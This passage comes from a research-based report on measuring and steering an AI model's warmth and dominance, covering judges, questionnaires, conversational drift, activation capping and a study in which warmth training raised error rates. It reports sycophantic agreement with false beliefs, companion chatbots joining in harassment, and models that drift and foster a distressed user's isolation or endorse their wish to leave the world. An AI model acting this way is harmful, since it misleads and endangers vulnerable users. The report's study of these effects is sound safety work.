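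The study shows that the system works in live conversations and that its states move in the planned directions. Blind ratings of the saved replies would show whether the text matched those states, and would require no new participants.

### Counting words

Word counts are easy to produce and repeat, and they work best for confirming that two versions of an assistant write differently. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into online groups of three, in which some teammates were undisclosed AI systems with a supportive or a contrarian persona. Using LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories, they confirmed that the two personas differed in emotional and relational language.

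However, the counts missed much of what people reacted to. Contrarian teammates lowered psychological safety, meaning how comfortable people felt speaking up, and the measured differences in wording explained little of this effect, though somewhat more of the effect on the quality of the discussion.

A plausible word list can also measure the wrong thing. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared several counts with ratings by 151 people. Longer replies tended to seem more verbose, with a correlation of .44. But models that used more phrases from a list of refusals tended to seem less guarded, with a correlation of −.42, so Contreras discarded the list.

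Dominance is probably harder than warmth to measure by counting linguistic features. "Don't resign yet" and "Don't go to any trouble for me" both contain an imperative, but only the first is dominant. Hedges are just as ambiguous, as in the submissive replies about the job. A language model can take more context into account. The warmth metric in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses one to compare how probable a text is after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said".

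### Human readers and model judges

Only human readers can show how people perceive an assistant, but their impressions of one trait affect their ratings of another. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, raising a model's warmth from minimal to medium increased perceived warmth by 1.75 points, while raising only its competence from minimal to medium increased perceived warmth by 1.1 points. The more competent replies may actually have been warmer, or people may feel more kindly towards an assistant that helps them. Ratings of perceived warmth cannot distinguish these explanations, which is a reason to have trained raters score the wording as well.

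Raters should also not know which version they are reading. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. A rater who knows that a reply comes from the "warm" version may well rate it as warmer because they expect it to be.

How consistently judges answer also depends on what they are asked. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges disagreed about which response was better, they still agreed 86% of the time on which had more of a given attribute. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 selected cases, with 93% agreement on attributes and 58% on the overall choice. Asking which reply takes the lead more should therefore give more consistent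 answers than asking which has the better style.

Some of that agreement comes from filtering. Cao and colleagues showed the judges each pair of responses in both orders and counted an attribute judgment only if the judge chose the same response both times. They also left out two judges that strongly favoured one position. When the judges disagreed overall, their agreement on individual attributes still ranged from 64% on factual accuracy to 92% on harmfulness.

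Model judges can agree with each other and still differ from people. Across Contreras's 25 models, ratings by model judges and by people correlated at .51 on average. The correlation was .55 for boldness (original, confident and opinionated replies) but only .25 for deference (here, staying within the request and withholding judgment). Neither trait is exactly dominance, but deference is close to its low end. Together with the results from the German messages, this suggests checking model judges more carefully on dominance than on warmth.

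People may also find dominance harder to rate than warmth. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people who rated online comments agreed much more about respect (.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about status (.54), though these items measure aspects of hate speech and correspond only loosely to warmth and dominance. Among the model raters, more capable models tended to rate more severely (a correlation of .52), so a team that upgrades its judge model partway through a project should rescore the earlier replies with the new one.

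Detailed scoring instructions usually help. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a test on 859 text-based therapy sessions in which guidelines with concrete descriptions of behaviour raised the correlation between model and human ratings by about 24%. For a subtle item on whether counsellor and client liked each other, GPT-4's correlation rose by 76%. But the best overall correlation was only about .50, and the models were older. The longer prompt for the German messages was much less detailed than these guidelines. It gave an example for only one end of the scale and nothing for the middle, where most ordinary messages belong.

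Judges also need enough context to interpret a reply. The judge prompt in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the user's message, the assistant's reply and a definition of the behaviour in question. Seeing the user's message would help a judge assess dominance, since "Do it today" is a command in most conversations but just an answer if the user asked, "Should I do it today or tomorrow?"

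Comparing two replies is easier than scoring each one, but it shows only which is warmer, not by how much. Best–worst scaling produces a graded scale from comparisons by having raters pick the highest and lowest item in each of many small sets. *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* used this method for warmth and competence.

### What questionnaires can and cannot show

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind developed a prominent framework for giving personality tests to language models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied it to 18 models. The measurements were reliable and valid for some of them under specific prompts, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and those trained to follow instructions. Prompts could also shape chosen personality traits in the models' text. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed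 version in 2025.

The work makes questionnaires more rigorous, but it doesn't justify using one as the only check on an assistant. Gregory Serapio-García, a lead researcher on that work, warned in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

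Contreras tested whether questionnaires fail because they were designed for people. He wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The models' answers were highly consistent but barely matched people's ratings of the models' replies, with an average correlation of .09. The correlation was −.10 for deference and .10 for boldness. Only verbosity had a noticeably higher correlation, .40, and even that figure is uncertain with 25 models.

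A questionnaire that models fill in about themselves can look more accurate when checked against a model judge than when checked against people. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The self-descriptions and the judges' ratings may reflect the same assumptions about what a good assistant is like.

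A questionnaire can also alter the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, then gave them the task. Within one conversation, stated intentions predicted sycophancy fairly well (a correlation of .47), whereas Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply. The models had apparently been following their earlier answers, which were still in the text they were reading. Persona prompts made the answers more consistent between conversations but did not make the models' behaviour match them.

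Other studies have also found problems with using personality questionnaires on language models. According to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), links between a model's trait scores and its behaviour ran in the expected direction only 45% to 62% of the time, depending on the trait. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that questionnaire answers predicted behaviour poorly even when the test scenarios closely matched the questionnaire statements.

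For a developer, a questionnaire is mainly useful as a quick test of whether the model has picked up its instructions. If the system prompt asks for warmth and the model describes itself as cold, something has probably gone wrong. The developer still has to read the replies to check that they are warm, even when the model describes itself that way.

### Testing for side effects

A method can score well for the intended style and still make the text worse. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a steering vector that produced the intended emotion in 73% of texts. At a higher strength, it did so in 92%, more than any prompt, but fluency fell from 4.5 to 2.4 out of 5. They therefore discarded any method that scored below 4 for text quality.

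Changing an assistant's style can have side effects even when its replies remain fluent. Steering models towards joy made them more likely to go along with false information and less careful about privacy, while steering them towards anger made them more toxic but better at withholding private information. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) found that personality prompts changed results on tests of ability and safety. Since the direction of such effects is hard to guess, a style test should include some tasks with known answers and compare the replies' length, certainty and advice.

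The remaining side effect is spillover between the two axes. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, provide a way to measure it. They treat the original text, the target and the result as points in a space with one dimension per trait, and calculate three quantities:

- steering error = the distance from the result to the target
- miscalibration = the shortfall or overshoot along the intended direction ÷ the intended distance
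- orthogonality = the sideways movement ÷ the distance actually moved

All three are zero for a perfect result. Orthogonality is also the sine of the angle between the intended and actual changes, so it converts to a directional error in degrees.

Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts by changing their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length, while leaving the other features alone. The median orthogonality for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46° between the requested and actual changes. When asked to make a text harder to read, the model also made it more formal. It did better on requests that matched this tendency than on requests for harder but less formal text. If language models associate warmth with deference, they could have similar difficulty with requests to be both warmer and more dominant.

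Telling a model not to change anything else did not eliminate side effects. Generating four versions and choosing the closest to the target helped more, but it requires several times as much computation. A low orthogonality score can also be misleading, because a model can avoid side effects by changing almost nothing. One of the smaller models copied the original text in 13% of cases. A report therefore needs to give both the orthogonality score and the size of the intended change.

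### A protocol and a worked case

A developer with a modest budget could test a new style as follows:

1. Write down the target as a change on each axis, on a scale from −5 to 5, relative to the current assistant.
2. Collect about 60 real user messages, including complaints, disagreements and routine questions. For messages from the middle of a conversation, give every version the same history.
3. Generate replies with the current assistant, the steered one and a control. For activation steering, the control is a random change of the same size, since random neurons also shifted the replies in the single-neuron study. For a state machine, it is the same role description with a frozen state.
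4. Shuffle the replies and hide their origin. Ask people to rate warmth and dominance separately, with written examples for the middle and both ends of each scale.
5. Have model judges from other companies rate the same replies. Use them for larger tests only if their scores track the human ratings on both axes, after correcting any constant offset.
6. For each message, subtract the current assistant's rating from the steered assistant's, then average the differences.
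7. Check accuracy, advice, certainty, length and fluency.

The number of raters needed depends on how well they agree. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of n raters has a reliability of n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r). With a reliability of 0.6 each, about the level of the experts who rated the German messages, three raters reach 0.82. The online raters in Contreras's study agreed less, with values between 0.18 and 0.43. At 0.3, ten raters reach 0.81.

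Suppose the target is +2 for warmth and no change in dominance, but the raters find +1.5 for warmth and −0.5 for dominance. The assistant has become warmer, but also a little more deferential.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the intended shift | 1.5 ÷ 2 | 75% |
| Miscalibration | 0.5 ÷ 2 | 0.25 |
| Orthogonality | 0.5 ÷ √(1.5² + 0.5²) | 0.32 |
| Directional error | arctan(0.5 ÷ 1.5) | about 18° |
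| Steering error | √(0.5² + 0.5²) | 0.71 |

An error of 18° is less than half the width of one of the circle's eight regions. It is also well below the 46° from the rewriting test, although text length and reading difficulty are too different from warmth for a close comparison. The angle describes only the change in style, so an assistant that was already dominant may still be dominant afterwards.

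Before correcting the spillover, the developer should check that it is not just chance. If the change in dominance has a standard deviation of 1.5 across messages, its average over 60 messages has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √60, or about 0.19. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to −0.1, so dominance probably did fall, but the directional error could be from about 5° to 30°. With only 20 messages, the interval would include zero.

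Part of the one-quarter shortfall in warmth may come from how the raters use the scale. If they avoid high numbers, they may give +1.5 to a reply that deserves +2. Mixing in a few reference replies with agreed ratings would show whether the raters do this.

If the shortfall is real, the developer can correct it by asking for a third more warmth, since 2 ÷ 0.75 is about 2.7. If both effects grow in proportion, this will lower dominance by about 0.7, so the developer also has to raise dominance by that amount. The developer then needs to test the corrected assistant on new messages, because it was tuned to the old ones.

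## Why does the style shift during a conversation?

An assistant can pass the tests in the last section and still sound different twenty messages later. Some of these changes are useful, and some are drift, meaning the style moves away from the intended one. We can tell them apart by asking whether the designer specified the change in advance and whether it serves the task.

| | Serves the task | Does not serve the task |
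|---|---|---|
| Specified in advance | Adaptation: Herr Schneider softens when a learner treats him courteously | Design fault: a support assistant copies an angry customer's coldness, as its rules require |
| Not specified | Gap in the specification: a brisk assistant becomes gentler when a user mentions a death in the family | Drift: the same assistant becomes chatty and deferential over an hour of routine questions |

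The designer has to write the specification before reading the conversations, because almost any change looks reasonable in hindsight. The specification can be as short as "warmth between +1 and +3, dominance between 0 and +2, and warmth up to +4 if the user is distressed". Raters can then count the replies that fall outside the range for the situation.

A shift can come from the software that controls the personality state, from the way user and assistant react to each other, or from the language model.

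### Random changes by the controller

The worked example of Herr Schneider, the virtual patient, covered only one update. Suppose the conversation continues and the user stays neutral throughout. The patient's default is still very high dominance, and we again treat each narrow distribution as a single state, so only "very high" and "neutral" matter.

The software remembers its previous probabilities. After each message, the remembered share on neutral becomes 0.6 × the old share + 0.2, where the 0.2 comes from the neutral user. This share starts at 0 and approaches 0.5, where it stops changing because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. It affects the patient's next move as follows:

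- chance of moving from very high to neutral = 0.1 + 0.3 × the remembered share on neutral
- chance of moving back = 0.1 + 0.3 × the remembered share on very high

| Reply | Remembered share on neutral | Chance of leaving very high | Chance of leaving neutral | Chance that this reply is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
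| 5 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Once the chance of switching has settled at one in four, as in the last section, the patient keeps each manner for four replies on average. Over twenty replies, he switches about five times between setting conditions and making plain statements, even though the user has done nothing different.

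The designers specified these probabilities, but the timing of each switch doesn't depend on the conversation. Such switches may be acceptable in a moody patient, whom staff have to learn to handle, but they would serve no purpose in an assistant that helps with a tax return.

The software can instead always choose the most likely state, which Pielage and colleagues say greatly improves stability. But the patient's weights would then keep him in his default state, whatever the user did.

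In this simplified case, the long-run share of replies in which the patient follows the user is w_o ÷ (w_o + w_d), the weight on the user divided by the combined weight on the user and the default. The weight on the current state, w_c, doesn't affect that share, only how often he switches. When w_o and w_d are equal, the long-run chance of a switch is (1 − w_c) ÷ 2, so raising w_c from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers it from 25% to 10%. This makes the patient steadier but slower to react when a user really changes.

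A developer can get some of both by always choosing the most likely state and giving the current state less weight. If the weights are 0.1 for the default, 0.2 for the current state, 0.4 for the previous probabilities and 0.3 for the user, the total for neutral is 0.30 after the user's first neutral message, 0.45 after the second and 0.525 after the third. One stray message would therefore not change the patient's state. He would make demands for two more replies, become neutral in the third and stay neutral as long as the user did.

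Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, apply a similar idea to a stored profile of the user's preferences. Their method, CORE, keeps evidence from the latest message separate from the stored profile and accounts for uncertainty before revising the profile. They report better personalisation and robustness in conversations with ambiguous statements, contradictions and social pressure. The same rule could stop an ambiguous "No." from changing an assistant's warmth, although a preference profile is not a personality state.

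### Feedback between user and assistant

The assistant's style can also shift because the assistant and the user react to each other. A simple model shows when these reactions make the shift keep growing. In this model, a party's deviation is the difference between its current warmth and its normal level, which for the assistant is the intended level.

- assistant's next deviation = a × its own last deviation + b × the user's last deviation
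- user's next deviation = a × their own last deviation + b × the assistant's last deviation

The weight a measures how long a mood lasts, and b measures how strongly each side copies the other. If a is between 0 and 1, deviations die out when (1 − a)² is greater than b² and grow when (1 − a)² is less than b².

If a = 0.6, then (1 − a)² = 0.16. Deviations die out when b = 0.3, because b² is 0.09, which is below 0.16, but they grow when b = 0.45, because b² is then about 0.20. In the table below, the user starts one point warmer than usual and the assistant starts at its intended warmth.

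| Round | User, b = 0.3 | Assistant, b = 0.3 | User, b = 0.45 | Assistant, b = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

In both cases the user cools down during the first two rounds, so a developer who tested only short conversations could easily miss the difference.

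If one side stays one point warmer permanently, the other ends up b ÷ (1 − a) points warmer, which is 0.75 in the first case and about 1.13 in the second. Deviations grow when this value is above 1, because each side then gives back more than it receives.

If the two sides react with different strengths, the product of their b values replaces b². With 0.45 for the user and 0.3 for the assistant, the product is 0.135, which is below 0.16, so deviations die out, though slowly. A designer can therefore prevent a runaway by making only the assistant less responsive. The virtual patient already has this protection because his default and the user have equal weights, so a lasting change in the user's recorded state moves his average at most half as far. Users would have to move more than two points for every point he moved before the loop ran away.

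Mirrored dominance reinforces itself in the same way as copied warmth, even though each side moves against the other. A user who becomes slightly more dominant makes the assistant more deferential, which leaves the user more room to take charge. Both b values are now negative, but their product is positive, so the condition is the same. The numbers in the table also stay the same, except that the assistant's have a minus sign. With b = −0.45, the user gradually takes over every decision while the assistant offers fewer and fewer opinions.

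This changes if users answer dominance with dominance, as the delayed effect among the 182 strangers suggests they might. If the assistant still defers to a dominant user, its b is negative and the user's is positive. Both sides' dominance then swings above and below its normal level, and with a = 0.6 and b = ±0.45 the swings shrink by a quarter each round. Whether mirrored dominance is stable in chat depends on how users react to an assistant that defers, which can't be answered from studies of two people talking.

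The model says only whether small deviations grow. Real conversations have other limits, since rating scales end, topics change and people stop replying.

### How companion chatbots follow users' emotions

The best evidence that chatbots copy their users comes from companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends or partners. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar services had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A classifier scored every turn from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. They then estimated how much the score of a reply rose for each unit of the same emotion in the user's preceding turn:

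| Emotion | Rise in the chatbot's reply |
|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 |
| Love | 0.308 |
| Optimism | 0.191 |
| Sadness | 0.166 |
| Disgust | 0.118 |
| Anger | 0.113 |
| Fear | 0.089 |
| Surprise | 0.068 |

The chatbots followed users' joy about three times as closely as users' anger, and they were more joyful and less angry than their users overall. But when a user's anger score first passed 0.5, the replies became angrier than the chatbots' average. The same happened with the other seven emotions.

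They also played along with about 60% to 70% of strongly sexual or violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, according to GPT-4.1's classification. These shares are rough because the classification matched human judgments only 61% of the time.

In terms of the feedback model, this suggests a positive b on the chatbot's side. A loop also needs users to follow the chatbot, and there is little evidence that they do. In seven of the eight cases, the user was the first to express an emotion strongly, so users seem mostly to have set the tone. The excerpts averaged fewer than six turns, which is too short to see a spiral, and people tend to post their most striking conversations. Some of the similarity may not be copying, because two parties who discuss a funeral will both use sad words. Emotion also differs from warmth, since a kind reply to bad news may score high for sadness.

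When two language models talk, each can influence the other's replies. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies gradually moved towards a pattern specific to that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. When different models debated, each pulled the other towards its own pattern, but some had more influence than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. These patterns include the content of replies as well as their style.

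Ko and Geiping also describe a case that resembles the growing half of the table. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed but unconfirmed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positivity, which is what one would expect if each side's b were too high.

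### When instructions fade

An assistant's style can shift even if its personality state and the user's manner stay constant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a 2026 paper on simulated conversations, reviews several studies in which models followed their instructions less closely as conversations grew longer. One study found significant drift within eight rounds and proposed attention decay as the cause. On this explanation, the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text that the model draws on, so recent messages increasingly outweigh it.

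The style can still shift when the steering is done inside the model. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a system that represents a persona as a fixed list of numbers. The persona's influence weakened as the dialogue grew, and replies returned to the base model's usual behaviour. If an assistant is friendly by default, this fading would be much more noticeable with a cold or commanding style than with a warm one.

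*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) found that, across 449 sessions, assistants for older adults' care drifted from their assigned role, rather than from a style, in about one turn in ten. In five of the six types of session, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle, whereas fading alone would make it most frequent at the end. In sessions about physical wellness, it rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. In sessions about the user's past, it never exceeded 6%, so drift evidently depends on the subject of the conversation as well as its length.

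### The Assistant Axis

Some conversation topics move a model away from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues had each of three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, using five system prompts per character and 240 questions. A judge model removed replies that were out of character. They then averaged the activations for each character to get one vector, or two if the model sometimes played the character fully and sometimes only partly. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to ones such as evaluator and consultant, and the model's default character was close to the evaluator and consultant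 end.

The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction, which they calculated in the same way as the steering vectors described earlier:

- axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation while fully playing other characters

In a test of what moves a model along the axis, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested had no system prompt. They drifted only slightly when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from the assistant end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

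| Messages that kept the model near its default | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Emotional disclosures by a vulnerable user |
| Technical questions | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
| Requests to edit a text | Demands to describe its experiences |
| Practical how-to questions | Requests to write in a particular author's voice |

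The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. The model's position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just written, and much of the apparent drift may occur because users' messages gradually become more emotional. The shift can also reverse, as in one conversation where Qwen began as a broker of insider information and moved back towards its default after several requests for ordinary explanations.

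This axis is distinct from both warmth and dominance. Lu and colleagues took models that had not yet had assistant training and steered them towards the assistant end. The models then described themselves as friendly and kind more often, which suggests that warmth increases in that direction. Yet some replies from models that had drifted away from the assistant end also sounded very warm. Qwen told an isolated simulated user, "I will be with you forever", and did not encourage them to talk to anyone else. A developer who measured only warmth might have scored that reply as a success.

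*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction to measure whether a model is acting as an assistant or playing a role, but does not treat it as the only possible assistant direction.

### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues prevent this drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. With p for the current position, τ for the minimum and v for the axis, scaled to a length of 1:

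- new activation = old activation − v × min(p − τ, 0)

If the minimum is 5 and the current position is 3, the formula adds 2 × v, which moves the activation to 5. At a position of 7, min(2, 0) is 0, so the activation doesn't change. Unlike ordinary steering, which pushes every activation, capping changes only those below the minimum. Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the assistant's typical position and applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

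Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. It did not lower the combined results on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The settings were chosen using these same tests, so the result on new prompts could be somewhat worse. Without capping, the prompts worked 65% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful replies about 26% to 35% of the time.

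These prompts were deliberate attacks, and the evidence on natural drift consists of a few case studies. In one, Llama gradually claimed a special relationship with a distressed simulated user and eventually endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the model recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. All three models are open and were not trained in step-by-step reasoning, and no study with human users has yet confirmed the pattern.

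A developer could apply the same formula to a warmth vector. The formula sets a minimum, and replacing "min" with "max" makes it set a maximum. Using both versions would let warmth vary only within a range, whereas parameterised steering moves every activation to one position. Capping on the Assistant Axis is less suitable for a character such as Herr Schneider, because it could pull him towards the manner of a helpful consultant. Lu and colleagues did not measure how capping affects warmth or dominance.

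### The same personality in different tasks

A change of task can alter the style too. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) prompted one language model agent to show a high or low level of a single Big Five trait and had it talk to a neutral agent. The two got acquainted, argued over a refund, decided which artworks to rescue from a museum fire, or discussed something painful. The personality prompts were the same in all four tasks.

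A model judge found the differences between high and low trait levels clearest when the agents were getting acquainted or rescuing art, and weaker in the refund dispute and the painful conversation. Word counts showed almost none of this variation. Agents with high agreeableness scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in every task, and those with low agreeableness scored 4.6 or 4.7. The agents' vocabulary apparently stayed much the same across tasks, even though the overall impression changed.

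Agreement also depended on the task. Highly agreeable agents reached a joint decision about the art in 90% of conversations, compared with 70% for disagreeable ones. In the refund dispute, the figures were 20% and 0%. All four rates are multiples of ten, which suggests only about ten conversations per condition.

Han and colleagues interpret the changes through Whole Trait Theory, which treats a person's trait as a range of momentary behaviour with a stable average. An extravert, for example, is more outgoing at a party than at a funeral. Because the agents' changes were coherent, Han and colleagues consider them adaptation rather than inconsistency. But coherence does not meet the test at the start of this section, because nobody had specified how agreeable a customer in a dispute should be. The task instructions may have outweighed the personality prompt. A developer who wants the same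 warmth in complaints and small talk has to measure it separately in each.

Training could leave similar gaps. If a model has learned to be warm only in conversations like its training examples, it may return to its old manner when the user changes the subject. This would look like drift, even though no effect had built up over the conversation.

Research on AI misconduct suggests that the choice of training material matters. Anthropic found in May 2026 that training on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably had a wider effect. It is not yet known whether the same holds for conversational style.

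An assistant's style may also depend on the model and the language. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compares the values Claude expresses in 300,000 conversations, using scales such as one from emotional warmth to rigour. A developer who moves an assistant to a new model should therefore check its style again, even if the instructions are the same.

### Finding the cause of a shift

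A developer who sees an unwanted shift can rule out causes one at a time:

| Test | If the shift disappears |
|---|---|
| Freeze the personality state and rerun the conversation | The controller caused it |
| Keep the state frozen and use scripted messages whose manner never changes | The user's changing manner contributed, perhaps through feedback |
| Send the message that preceded an off-target reply in a new conversation | The earlier conversation contributed |

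For the second test, replaying the original messages is not enough, because they already contain the user's reactions to the drifting assistant. Each test also needs several runs, since a model's replies vary by chance.

If the new conversation produces the same off-target reply, the message probably caused it, and the developer can write an instruction for messages of that kind. If the earlier conversation caused it, a short reminder may be enough. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions, in which some drifted substantially from their usual assistant manner. Compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation to save space, did not reliably restore that manner. A single exchange of about 78 tokens, placed just before the next question or task, moved all 23 models back towards their usual manner. The models were continuing transcripts that other systems had produced,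 so the reminder might work differently on models that have drifted in their own conversations.

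## Does a warmer assistant make more mistakes?

An assistant can keep its intended style for a whole conversation and still give wrong answers. In one large experiment that tested warmth directly, five language models gave wrong answers about seven percentage points more often after they were trained to sound warmer. The difference was larger when users sounded sad or stated a false belief. Researchers disagree about how much of this effect comes from warmth itself, and some ways of making a model warmer have reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all.

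### The Oxford experiment

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute published the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They fine-tuned 2024 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

The training data came from conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. The researchers sampled equally from six types of exchange, including factual questions, coding and refusals, so that the models would not associate warmth with one kind of task. The sample contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o was told to rewrite each reply to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals. The models' warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through this data and then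 levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after its second pass. Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

Both versions of each model then answered questions from four sets:

| Question set | What it tests | Questions | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge, reworded as questions about a relative | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
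| MASK Disinformation | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 500 | 4.9 |

In the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. To check the marking, two of the researchers also marked 235 answers. They agreed with each other on 95.7% of these answers, while one agreed with GPT-4o on 90.2% and the other on 86.0%. An answer passed if any part of it matched the correct one, so friendly padding alone could not lower a model's score.

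The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, after allowing for differences between models and tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence to the questions about the user's feelings, their relationship with the assistant or the importance of the question. In a separate comparison, the user also stated a wrong answer as their own belief.

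| Added to the question | Gap between warm and original models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the assistant | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief, averaged over all contexts | 11.0 |

Sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion, since anger and happiness made no significant difference. The original models also made more errors when the user stated a false belief, but the warm models were about 40% more likely to endorse it. The warm models' error rate was about 11 points higher than the original models' when the user stated a false belief and about 7 points higher when the user stated no belief, so agreeing with the user accounts for roughly 4 of the 11 points and ordinary inaccuracy for the rest.

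### Why the headlines give larger numbers

In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. That range is hard to reconcile with the average of 7.4, but the average covers all five models, while the higher range fits the more affected models and the harder conditions. The accuracy losses below come from the preprint, whose figures may differ slightly from those in *Nature*. Each is in percentage points and covers all four question sets together.

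| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

On plain questions, only Mistral Small lost more than 10 points. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, lost less than 7 points in all four conditions. Sadness greatly widened the gap in Qwen and the two Llama models, but without a false belief it narrowed the gap in GPT-4o and Mistral Small. A developer therefore cannot assume the 11.9-point average applies to a particular model.

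Several press accounts also confused percentages with percentage points, which can make the same result look much larger or smaller. Two cells of the table illustrate the difference:

| | GPT-4o, plain question | Qwen 32B, sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before training | 8.2% | 23.2% |
| Wrong answers after training | 12.2% | 50.7% |
| Rise in percentage points | 4.1 | 27.5 |
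| Rise in the number of mistakes | 50% | 119% |
| Relative fall in accuracy | 4% | 36% |

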